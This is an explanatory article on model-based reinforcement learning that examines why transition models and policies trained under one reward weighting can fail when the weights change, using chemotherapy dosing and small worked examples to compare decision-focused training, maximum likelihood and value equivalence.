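# Models and policies trained on one reward weighting: why they can fail when the weights change, and how to train for a range of weights

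## Reward weights, learned models and the gap between training and deployment

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses that model to plan. One use is chemotherapy dosing, where the model predicts how a tumour and the level of drug in the body will change with or without a dose, and a planning algorithm looks for the schedule with the best predicted outcome. The best outcome depends on priorities. A hospital might have its model built when shrinking the tumour matters most, and later use it in palliative care, where side effects matter more. Although the biology is the same, the palliative schedules may still turn out badly, because the model is a simplification and its makers may have chosen what to simplify to suit the original priorities.

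Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023) start from this situation in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*. The Machine Learning for Healthcare conference published the paper as Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024). The second and third versions of the preprint report partly different experiments, and the dosing details below come from the third.

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy wanted to derive treatment policies from trial data but found no obviously correct way to score a patient's progress (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, 2010). A policy that minimises symptoms tends to choose aggressive drugs with severe side effects, while one that minimises side effects tends to choose milder drugs that do less for the disease. Patients, doctors and families decide the balance in the clinic,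 based on preferences the analyst does not know when analysing the data.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. The *state* s describes the present situation. In the dosing problem, it consists of the mean diameters of three kinds of tumour tissue, the drug concentration and the time step. An *action* a is a choice open to the agent, here whether to give temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug. The *transition function* T gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

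At each step the agent also receives a *reward* R(s, a), a number that scores the step. What matters in the end is the total over time, in which later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast they fade: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The expected discounted total is the policy's *return*:

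J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over random outcomes. If the states in this sum follow the real transition function, J is the *true return*. If a learned model supplies the states instead, the sum is only a prediction.

To find a good policy, a planner usually works with the *action-value function* Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which s′ is the next state:

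Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value Q of an action in a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state on. Once the planner has solved this equation, the policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

### The weighted reward

With several objectives there are several reward functions, R₁ to R_K. The work discussed here combines them in a weighted sum:

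R_w(s, a) = Σ_k w_k R_k(s, a), with Σ_k w_k = 1

The numbers w_k are the *reward weights*. In the dosing problem, R₁ rewards a fall in tumour diameter and R₂ penalises the concentration of the drug. The simulator and its reward come from *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen Selection* (Yauney and Shah, 2018). Yauney and Shah fixed the weights at 0.1 for tumour reduction and 0.5 for the drug penalty because, according to Sharma and colleagues, those values shrank tumours enough across the patient population. Fixed weights don't let a clinician choose a different balance, so Sharma and colleagues kept R₁ and R₂ separate and let the weights vary.

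A weighted sum has a convenient property. Every policy has a true return J_k(π) on each objective taken alone, and its return under the weights w is the weighted sum of those:

J_w(π) = Σ_k w_k J_k(π)

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain this with a mine that yields several minerals. A mining policy produces some number of kilos of each mineral, regardless of the prices. The prices change daily, so the policy's value on a given day is the kilos of each mineral multiplied by that day's price, summed over the minerals.

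Some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. In the same example, the owner may want to please two clients by digging at a site that holds some of both minerals, even though a single-mineral site would earn more whatever the prices. The methods in the following sections do not address such preferences.

### From a learned model to a true return

A learned transition model T_θ is a formula or a table with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Its effect on a patient runs through a chain:

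parameters θ → model T_θ → action values under R_w → planned policy π(θ, w) → true return J_w(θ)

The parameters θ determine the model's predictions. The planner then solves the Bellman equation with T_θ in place of the real transition function and R_w as the reward, which gives the best available policy if the model is right. The real environment is involved only in the last step, when the agent follows this policy and collects rewards that add up to the true return, J_w(θ). This measures a model by the policies it produces, so two models with very different predictions have the same true return if they lead to the same actions.

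The weights enter the chain after the model. When the weights change, the agent replans and may arrive at a quite different policy, but it still uses the same model, T_θ.

That matters because the agent is trained before it is used. In the *training phase* described by Sharma and colleagues, the learner can run a faithful simulator of the environment any number of times. It is given the training weights w̄ and a distribution over the weights that may come later. In the *deployment phase*, the agent receives its deployment weights w but no longer has the simulator, so it has to plan with the model it kept from training. In the dosing problem, the training weight on tumour reduction is 0.75, and the deployment weight can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

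Roijers and colleagues describe the same order of events for a public transport system that must pay for its pollution with credits bought on an open market. The price of a credit determines the weight of pollution relative to travel time, and it changes constantly. For a complex system, computing a new plan from scratch every day may be infeasible, so the heavy computation has to be done before the price is known.

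### Why the model is too simple to be correct

If an agent had a perfect transition model, it could respond to a change of weights by planning again, which would take some computing time but would find the best policy for the new weights. If the model cannot be perfect, planning again may not find that policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, by Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, calls a class of models *misspecified* when no member of it can capture the true dynamics, either because the designers know too little about the system or because they want a small model. One of the paper's test systems is a thin plate in a channel of flowing water, which the controller has to keep pointing into the current. Nobody can write down the exact behaviour of the water, so any compact model of the plate is wrong in some situations.

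Joseph and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data and computation, the model with the smallest prediction error need not lead to the best policy. They split the resulting loss into two parts. *Representational bias* is the gap between the best policy of all and the best policy that any model in the class can produce. *Learning bias* is the gap between that second policy and the one the learner produces, and a better learning method can reduce it. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that existing methods could guarantee good control only by assuming that the real system belonged to the class of models under consideration.

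The dosing model is a clear example. In the simulator, a system of differential equations governs how the tumour grows and shrinks. Sharma and colleagues replace it with a linear model, in which each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the present state and the action. Their model for intensive-care records has a different fault. It predicts a patient's next condition from the present one alone, although the records suggest that the condition one step earlier also matters.

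People choose such models knowing their limits, because a model with few parameters needs less data, and large data sets from real systems can be expensive or dangerous to collect. In medicine, a small model is also easier to inspect. The linear model that best predicts the drug level in the dosing problem sets the next concentration at 0.76 times the present one, plus 0.76 if the patient gets a dose, with no contribution from the size of the tumour. A clinician can read that equation and object to it, which is hardly possible with the millions of parameters in a large neural network. Planning with a linear model is also faster. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for linear models, returned a dosing policy in less than a second, while Sharma and colleagues say that a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values by trial and error, takes hours to train. An agent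 that must plan again for every new set of weights benefits from this speed each time.

### Keeping the policy and keeping the model

When the weights change, an agent can keep its old policy or use its old model to plan a new one. The two approaches can fail in different ways, as a small example shows. The example uses four actions from Lizotte and colleagues, each with two scores. The table presents the actions as treatments and the scores as symptom relief and freedom from side effects. The weight on symptom relief is w, and the weight on freedom from side effects is 1 − w.

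| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best choice when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | above 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | between 0.25 and 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | below 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Suppose an agent is trained at w = 0.75, where treatment A earns 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 and is the right choice. At deployment, w falls to 0.4. An agent with a *fixed policy* keeps giving A and now earns 0.44, while B would earn 0.56. The difference of 0.12 is its *regret*, the return it loses compared with the best policy available for the current weights. The return of a fixed policy is linear in w, so measuring the policy once on each objective is enough to calculate its return for every weighting before deployment.

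Suppose an agent with a *fixed model* overrates treatment D, predicting 0.8 for freedom from side effects when the true value is 0.4 (this error is an addition to the example). At w = 0.75 the error has no effect, because D still looks worse than A. When the agent plans again at w = 0.4, its model predicts 0.60 for D and 0.56 for B, so it switches to D, whose true value is only 0.36. It would have done better to keep its old policy of choosing A. At w = 0.1, however, planning with the same faulty model is better than keeping the old policy, because the agent again selects D, which earns 0.39, against 0.26 for A.

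In symbols, the true return of a fixed model is

J_w(θ) = Σ_k w_k J_k(π(θ, w))

and w appears in it twice, once in the sum and once inside the policy. The straight line is gone. In the example the plan switches from B to D as w falls past 0.5, where the model predicts a tie between them. In reality they are not tied, and the true return drops at that point from 0.55 to 0.35. A correct model produces no such drops, since it changes plans only where two policies really are equally good; Roijers and colleagues show that the best achievable return then traces a convex curve made of straight pieces. For a misspecified model, a good score under the training weights says little about the score a short distance away, and the only safe check is to plan and test at other weights as well.

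A third arrangement is to prepare a set of policies in advance, so that the agent can switch between them without planning at deployment. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) recommend this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, noting that an agent trained on a single objective needs retraining or updating whenever preferences change. If the agent computes the policies in a misspecified model, though, the model's errors carry over to them.

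### What stays the same

Hayes and colleagues also distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the environment. A change in preferences alters only the weights, not the transition function or the individual reward functions. When the environment changes, the same action in the same state begins to have different consequences, so even a model that was once perfect goes out of date. A model also goes out of date when an objective that was missing from training is added, because a new R_k is not just a new weighting of the old reward functions.

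In medicine, it can be hard to tell a difference in reward weights from a difference in dynamics. Sharma and colleagues mention patients who are more prone to side effects and so need lower doses, and they treat this as a difference in weights. That works if the drug moves through these patients' bodies as it does through everyone else's but the same concentration harms them more. If they clear the drug more slowly, the transition function is different, and no choice of weights will correct for that.

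## Why the same model error is harmless under one reward and costly under another

A planner uses a transition model to compute, for each action, the average value of the states that may come next. An error in the model's predictions does no harm as long as this average is still correct. Since the value of a state depends on the reward weights, the same error can leave the average correct under one set of weights and make it badly wrong under another.

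### The error that reaches the plan

Let V_w(s′) be the value of a next state s′ under the weights w, meaning the highest Q_w(s′, a′) among the actions available there. With the real transition function T, one planning update gives

R_w(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_w(s′)

With the learned model, T_θ takes the place of T. The agent knows the reward function, so the reward terms cancel when we subtract one update from the other, and what remains is

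error = γ Σ_s′ [ T(s′ | s, a) − T_θ(s′ | s, a) ] V_w(s′)

The square bracket contains the model's mistakes, which stay the same when the weights change. V_w determines how much each mistake counts, and it does change. (In the dosing problem the reward also depends on the next tumour size, so the reward for arriving in s′ has to be added to the value of s′.)

Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, describes the extreme case where every state has the same value. The error in expected value is then zero however wrong the model is, because its probabilities and the true ones both sum to one. Mistakes can also cancel in a less obvious way, as an example with three next states shows.

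| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | True average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Model's probability | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Value under the training weights | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value under the deployment weights | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The model puts all its probability on a state that never occurs. Under the training weights, that state's value happens to equal the average of the other two, so the planning update is still correct. Under the deployment weights, the state is worth 0, so the model's average falls to 0 while the true average is still 5.

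Values like these could come from a weighted sum of two objectives. Suppose the task ends in each of the three states, where the first objective gives rewards of 0, 10 and 10, and the second gives 0, 10 and 0. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the states are worth 0, 10 and 10w. The action's true average value is 5 for every w, but the model predicts 10w, which is correct at w = 0.5, too low below that and too high above it.

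As with treatment D in the previous section, a wrong average does no harm until it changes a decision. If the only alternative is an action worth 3 under all weights, and the model predicts that value correctly, the agent loses nothing until w falls below 0.3. Below 0.3, it switches to the alternative and loses 2 points, before discounting. Testing the agent at several weights, such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, would not reveal the error.

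Over a longer task, errors from successive steps add up. Sharma and colleagues prove that if no single update is off by more than ε, the planned action values are off by at most ε / (1 − γ), which is ten times ε when γ = 0.9. For a decision-focused model under weights other than the training weights, they have no measured ε, so they use the largest possible value. The resulting bound holds for any transition model, and at γ = 0.9 it is nine times the largest return that the rewards allow. It therefore allows for a failure but doesn't show that one occurs, and only experiments can determine how much such a model loses.

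If the model is correct, the bracket is zero for every next state, so the error is zero for any V_w. This is why exact replanning with a correct model finds the best policy for any weights. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) states the general version, that the true model gives correct updates for every policy and every value function. A misspecified model can still be good enough if the sum is close to zero for each V_w that will come up, but this is harder to achieve for a wider range of weights.

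### Fitting the data or fitting the return

The usual way to choose θ is maximum likelihood. Given recorded transitions, each with a state s_i, an action a_i and a next state s′_i, the learner solves

θ_ML = argmax over θ of Σ_i log T_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

No reward appears in this objective, and that gives maximum likelihood an advantage when weights change. With plenty of data, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities fit outcomes from the real system. Farahmand shows how the divergence limits the planning error:

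| Σ_s′ [ T − T_θ ] V | ≤ Σ_s′ | T − T_θ | · max |V| ≤ √(2 · KL) · max |V|

If the KL divergence is small, the planning error is small for every value function of moderate size, and therefore for all reward weights.

For a misspecified model, even the lowest achievable divergence may be well above zero, in which case the guarantee is loose. In the three-state example, the middle expression is 2 × 10 = 20, while the actual error before discounting is 0 or 5. The KL divergence is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to outcomes that occur. Maximum likelihood would rule out this model, even though planning with it works perfectly under the training weights.

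A maximum-likelihood fit also has to share a few parameters among all the transitions in the data, and the most frequent transitions count most. Sharma and colleagues point out that the fit can use up capacity on an action the best policy never takes, and then fail to separate two good actions that are close in value. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood may pick a different model even when the model class contains one that gives exactly the right updates for the relevant policies and values.

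Decision-focused training instead chooses the model with the highest true return under the training weights:

θ_DF = argmax over θ of J_w̄(θ)

If the optimiser finds the maximum, the decision-focused model does at least as well as the maximum-likelihood model under the training weights, because both come from the same class. Under other weights, it may do worse. An error that cancels under V_w̄, or that leaves the chosen actions unchanged, does not lower J_w̄, so it can grow to any size. Sharma and colleagues construct a small navigation task in which the training reward depends on only one of two coordinates, so the model can get the other wrong without lowering J_w̄.

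In the dosing experiment that Sharma and colleagues report in the third version of their preprint, the decision-focused model led to better dosing policies than the maximum-likelihood model, even though its predictions were worse. Its typical error in predicting the next drug concentration was 3.94, about 28 times the maximum-likelihood model's 0.14, and it also did worse on all three kinds of tumour tissue. In the maximum-likelihood model's equation for the drug level, the coefficients for the present concentration and for a dose are both 0.76. In the decision-focused model's equation, they are 0.64 and 0.60. That equation also subtracts an amount that grows as treatment goes on, although the data show no such effect. According to Sharma and colleagues, these coefficients make the planner more aggressive with the drug. This does little harm while tumour reduction carries three quarters of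 the weight, but a planner that underestimates the drug level will also underestimate the penalty for it, which matters more as the weight on side effects rises.

### How the idea developed

Joseph and colleagues, whose 2013 account of misspecification appears in the previous section, developed Reward Based Model Search, an early method for selecting a model by its return. The algorithm treats the model's parameters as an indirect description of a policy. It changes one parameter at a time, plans with the altered model, estimates the new policy's return and keeps the change if the estimate rises. To estimate returns without running each policy, it joins recorded transitions into artificial episodes. The search starts from both the maximum-likelihood solution and random points.

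In one test, Joseph and colleagues used a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They kept the goal on the right and added a second valley on the left, where gravity was four times as strong. Both methods had to use one set of parameters for the two valleys. Maximum likelihood fitted a compromise and never reached the goal within the 500-step limit. The return-based search ignored the left valley and got the car out in about 120 steps, as quickly as a planner with the true dynamics, even with a small rock in the car's path that the model could not represent. When the researchers removed the left-valley data by hand, maximum likelihood needed about 180 steps with the same rock, and it failed again with a rock that slowed the car twice as much.

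They also tried the method on the real plate in flowing water. With 45 minutes of recordings from poor controllers, the return-based model kept the plate upright for the full ten seconds in all ten trials, while the maximum-likelihood models kept it upright for about one second. The goal never moved in these experiments. If the mountain-car goal had moved to the left hill, the data the search had learned to ignore would have mattered, and a model tuned to the right-hand valley would have predicted the pull of gravity badly.

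Estimating a return for every candidate model is expensive. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a training loss that approximates the same aim. It squares the planning error from the formula above and averages it over the recorded states and actions. Since the learner does not know the right value function beforehand, the loss takes the worst case over a whole set F of candidates:

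loss(θ) = average over (s, a) of max over V in F of ( Σ_s′ [ T − T_θ ] V )²

The choice of F is decisive when the reward may change. If F contains the value functions for all the deployment weights, a low loss means small planning errors for all of them. A very broad F makes the method more like ordinary prediction. Farahmand notes that when F contains every function below a fixed steepness, the worst-case error is the Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. The maximum over F is hard to compute, however, and Farahmand's iterative version of 2018 drops it, instead fitting the model to the planner's current value function and refitting after each update. This is much simpler to compute, but the model is then fitted to the values of only one reward function.

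*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. The mismatch is that the learner optimises the likelihood of the next state in the hope of improving the reward. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward it produced. The two tended to rise together on data from expert runs, but had no clear relation on data covering the whole range of states.

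In a further test, the researchers started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, reduced the reward to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack on one model, it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, but it does show that a model with a high likelihood can still produce a poor controller.

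The proposed remedy is to give transitions less weight when training the model the further they lie from the best trajectory for the task. This helped when training data were scarce, but performance declined when the training points lay too close to the best trajectory. The method also requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Changing the reward weights would add another difficulty, because the best trajectory would change too.

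Lambert and colleagues also note that traditional system identification tries to cover all of a system's states, so that the model will serve any later task. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent usually collects data mostly on the way to its current goal. A maximum-likelihood model can therefore depend on the training weights through its data, even though its objective contains no reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly notes that overfitting a model to the agent's own data is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a critical problem when the environment changes.

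*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys and classifies proposed solutions to objective mismatch. One of these, training models with value-aware losses, had brought little improvement with deep networks. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to explain why, and returned to ordinary squared prediction error, rescaled by the gradient of the value function. Errors then count heavily where a small change in the state changes its value a lot, and hardly count where the value is flat. Because the gradient comes from the current value estimate, the model may be inaccurate in the states where a different reward would make the value steep.

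### Recent results

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that Farahmand's iterative loss and the loss of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, belong to one family and share a fault. If the model is stochastic, meaning it predicts several possible next states, estimating these losses from samples adds an unwanted term, the variance of the values the model predicts. Training then favours models that are too certain.

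In the three-state example, suppose the loss is the squared difference between the training values of two next states, one drawn from the model and one from the real environment. For the correct model, the two values differ by 10 half of the time, so the average loss is 50. The wrong model always predicts the state worth 5 and misses by 5 every time, so its loss is 25. The wrong model therefore gets the lower loss, even though it fails under the deployment weights.

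Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. Both models in the example then score 25. The correction removes the bias towards the wrong model but gives no reason to prefer the right one, since the two are equally good under the training values. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model, which always predicts a single next state, can be enough for correct one-step values in a random environment. Such a model predicts a state whose value equals the true average, as the wrong model in the example does, but that state may not have the average value under other weights. In their experiments, stochastic models sometimes did better, depending on the environment.

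*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the task determines which errors matter. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, and the rest are distractions, such as a colour that stays fixed for the whole episode. Wang and colleagues created 48 kinds of model by adding controlled amounts of noise to the true dynamics. Two of these models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when it used the model with nearly all its error in the distractions, and in 37% when it used the model with errors in the relevant numbers.

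Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, but it was −0.84 when Wang and colleagues counted only errors in the six relevant numbers. They then changed the task so that the colour determined which of two goals was rewarded, and the other goal became a hazard. Noise in the colour had been harmless in the original task, but in the new one the ranking of models with equal total error reversed.

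The experiment is cleaner than most real cases. The planner looks up exact values in a table that leaves out the distractions, so errors in the distractions cannot affect its choices. The experimenters also knew which numbers were relevant, and their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model failed. Their second task replaces the goals entirely, whereas a change of reward weights may be small. But because the models stayed the same while the task changed, the experiment isolates the effect that the error formula predicts.

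Two other 2026 works judge a model's accuracy relative to its purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that models trained to reproduce images break the value-aware principle when the images contain a lot of detail unrelated to the reward. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* proposes a "decision contract", a statement of the policies, value functions and outcomes for which a model must be accurate. A hospital that expects its priorities to change would have to include the range of reward weights in its contract, because detail that seems unnecessary under the training reward may be needed under other weights in that range.

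### Likelihood with a floor on the return

Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) combined the two ways of fitting a model. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, their method looks for the model that best explains the data among those that also produce a good policy:

maximise Σ_i log T_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i) subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ

The threshold δ is the lowest acceptable return under one fixed reward function. With a low δ, the solution is still the maximum-likelihood model, but a high δ allows only models whose return is nearly as high as the decision-focused model's.

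This compromise works well in the three-state example. Both the correct model and the wrong one pass the floor, and maximizing likelihood then selects the correct one, which is also right under the deployment weights. A misspecified model class contains no correct model. Maximizing likelihood then shifts the remaining errors to states where there is little data or where errors lower the likelihood only slightly, and these may be the states that become important under new weights.

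Sharma and colleagues object that the method fails to generalise to reward functions very different from the one used in training. The argument is sound in that the floor protects the return only under w̄. But the third version of their preprint does not test the method. Its experiments compare their own approach with plain maximum likelihood, plain decision-focused training and a decision-focused model retrained for each set of deployment weights, so they do not show how much the likelihood term helps after a moderate change of weights. Their alternative keeps the floor but replaces the likelihood with the average true return over a range of weights, so someone must specify that range before training, which the likelihood term does not require.

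## Why one training reward leaves several solutions tied

Training under one set of weights scores every candidate by a single number, its true return J_w̄. Policies that behave differently can have the same return, and so can models that make different predictions. This return gives no basis for choosing among the tied solutions, and the one the learner keeps may be much worse than the others once the weights change.

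### Two policies with the same score

Suppose there are two objectives. Policy A earns 10 on objective 1 and nothing on objective 2, while policy B earns 8 on both.

| Reward weights | Return of A = (10, 0) | Return of B = (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 8 | 8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 8 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 9.5 | 8 |

With training weights of (0.8, 0.2), policies A and B get the same score, so further testing under those weights can't show which is better. B is the better choice if objective 2 later gains weight, and A is better if objective 1 does.

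Since the return of a fixed policy is linear in the weights, the gap between two tied policies depends on how far the weights have moved:

J_w(A) − J_w(B) = Σ_k (w_k − w̄_k) [ J_k(A) − J_k(B) ]

In the example, the reward gap between the tied policies is ten times the change in the weight on objective 1. An agent that kept A loses only 0.1 when that weight falls from 0.8 to 0.79, so the gap between tied policies grows gradually as the weight changes.

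When policies A and B tie at the training weights, the weighted differences w̄_k [ J_k(A) − J_k(B) ] add up to zero. If every training weight is positive, each policy must therefore be better than the other on at least one objective, unless they match on all of them.

A training weight of zero removes this protection. Suppose the training weights are (1, 0) and a policy C earns (10, 8). A and C both score 10 in training, but C is better under every weighting that gives objective 2 a positive weight. A very small training weight is hardly safer. Under (0.99, 0.01), C scores 9.98 and A scores 9.90, and a learner that estimates returns from a limited number of noisy runs can easily miss a difference of less than 1%. Under equal weights, C scores 9 and A only 5.

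### Models that tie at one weighting and lose at all others

When the tied solutions are models, positive training weights no longer guarantee a trade-off between them. The agent plans again for each set of weights, so one model can produce many policies. Suppose the agent can choose A, B or a third policy, G, which earns (8.4, 6.4). Model 1 predicts the returns of all three policies correctly. Model 2 overestimates G's returns so much that the planner chooses G whatever the weights.

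| Weight on objective 1 | A | B | G | True return with model 1 | True return with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 (training) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 7.4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 | 6.4 |

The three policies still trade off against each other, since G beats A on objective 2 and B on objective 1. But an agent with model 1 can choose between A and B. It uses A when the weight on objective 1 is above 0.8 and B when the weight is below 0.8, so it does better than G in both cases. The two models tie in training, where both weights are positive, and model 2 is worse everywhere else.

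The training weights in this example lie exactly where the best policy changes. More often, two models stay tied as the weights move away from the training weights, until an error in one model makes the planner switch to a worse policy, as it did with treatment D.

The learner's choice among tied models can depend on arbitrary details of the search. A method that adjusts θ only when the true return rises has no direction to follow where the return is flat, so it stops at the first flat point it reaches. The starting values of the parameters can therefore determine how the agent performs under weights not used in training.

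### Value equivalence

The theory of value equivalence describes how large a set of interchangeable models can be and what makes it smaller. It rests on the planning update for a single policy π, which takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and returns a new one:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], with a chosen by π

A learned model gives its own version of this update, using its predictions of s′. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if their updates agree for every policy in Π and every function in V. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will then get the same results from either model.

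This relation is stricter than a tie. Tied models only have to produce the same true return, and a model with badly wrong values can do that if the actions it leads to happen to be good. Model 2 above, for example, is wrong about G even under the training weights.

Every policy or function added to the two sets is a further condition for a model to meet, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink. Grimm and colleagues put a limit on its size. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the models equivalent to the true one form a set of dimension at most

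|S| ( |S| |A| − m k )

In an environment with 20 states and 2 actions, each of the 40 state-action pairs has a probability for each of 20 next states. Since these 20 probabilities sum to one, 19 of them are free, which makes 760 free numbers in all. Two policies, one for each action, are enough to cover every policy. After that, only new functions narrow the set of models. Each independent function lowers the limit by 40, and with 20 functions it reaches zero, leaving only the true model.

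### What additional rewards contribute

The formula suggests that training on more reward functions should help, since different rewards produce different value functions. But not every new reward adds a condition. Grimm and colleagues also show that a function removes no further models if it is a weighted sum of functions already in V. When the reward functions are known, as they are here, the value of a fixed policy under the weights w is just such a sum:

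v_π,w = Σ_k w_k v_π,k

where v_π,k is the policy's value on objective k alone. A model that handles each of the K objectives correctly for that policy therefore handles every weighting of them. Testing the same policy at a hundred further weightings would add nothing. New weights become informative when they make a different policy optimal, because that policy brings K value functions of its own.

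Training on a single weighted sum imposes a much weaker condition because errors on separate objectives can cancel. In the three-state example, the wrong model is 5 too high on one objective and 5 too low on the other, and these errors cancel in the sum. Checking each objective separately would rule out that model without a second set of weights.

All this assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If it isn't, adding policies and functions still shrinks the set, but there is no correct model at the end of the process. Grimm and colleagues prove that once the two sets include all policies and all functions, the set of equivalent models either contains the true model or is empty. For a misspecified class, then, further rewards help to separate tied models only up to a point. Beyond it, no model satisfies all the conditions, and the learner has to decide which errors to accept. Grimm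 and colleagues make this decision with a loss that adds up the disagreements:

loss(θ) = Σ over π in Π, v in V of ‖ T_π v − T_π^θ v ‖

Here T_π^θ is the update that the learned model gives. Only the functions that the designer includes in the sum affect the compromise.

They tested this loss with models deliberately made too small to reproduce the environment in full, by restricting the transition table to a low rank. The tests used two standard problems, a grid of four connected rooms and a game of catching a falling object. The learner collected data by acting at random, and V consisted of the true value functions of randomly generated policies. Over 30 runs, models trained with the loss led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models at every model size and every size of V, and the advantage was greatest for the smallest models. The experiments support fitting a small model to its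 intended use. But the value functions all came from the reward of the task at hand, so the experiments don't show how such a model performs when the reward changes.

### Equivalent models that are not the true one

The conclusion that enough conditions leave only the true model depends on requiring correct updates for arbitrary functions, including many that are not the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax this requirement. They consider applying a policy's update k times in a row instead of once. As k grows, the result depends less and less on the function at the start, and in the limit it is simply the policy's value function. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value:

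v_π^θ = v_π for every π in Π

Several models can satisfy this definition even when Π contains every policy. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward only for a clean floor, and its state also records how much noise it is making. If the noise doesn't affect the floor, it doesn't affect any policy's value, so a model can predict the noise in any way. Under the 2020 definition, the model would eventually have to predict the noise correctly too.

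Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with any of the remaining models gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The proof requires Π to include all deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, but no others. If Π omits even one, that policy may be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it.

The guarantee holds only for the reward function used to compute the values. If the robot's owners start to mind the noise, a model that predicted noise arbitrarily is no longer equivalent to the real environment, even though it was equivalent for every policy under the old reward.

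The definition extends to several objectives, though the paper does not take this step. If a model gives every deterministic policy its true value on each of the K objectives, then by the weighted sum above it also gives each of those policies its true value under all weights. Planning with it is therefore optimal for any weighting. Such a model can still be wrong about anything that affects none of the objectives. An agent that must cope with changing weights needs a model that covers every objective that may receive weight, but not a complete model of its environment. If the model class is too small to contain such a model, ties and compromises return.

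### Whether many solutions are an advantage

Several researchers consider it useful to have many equally good models. Grimm and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that equivalent models are equally suitable for planning, so a designer may choose among them on other grounds, such as which is simplest to represent or learn. The 2021 paper also sees a benefit in having several models left, since some may be easier to learn than others. An acceptable model is also easier to find when there are more of them.

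Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues dispute this view in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (preprint, April 2023 version). They attribute it also to Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2022), whose *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* trains a model by following the gradient of the return. Sharma and colleagues accept that any of the tied models will do if the reward never changes, and that having many of them may even help. They object when a model will be reused under other weights, because tied models can differ in how well they transfer.

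The disagreement is thus about how long the reward will stay the same. The argument for choosing the simplest tied model is sound for a game whose scoring never changes, but incomplete for a hospital that will change its priorities, because simplicity is not evidence that a model will perform well under the new weights. A large set of tied models is still useful to that hospital because it provides alternatives to choose from, provided the hospital can test them at other weights before it loses access to the simulator.

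### One step size for two directions

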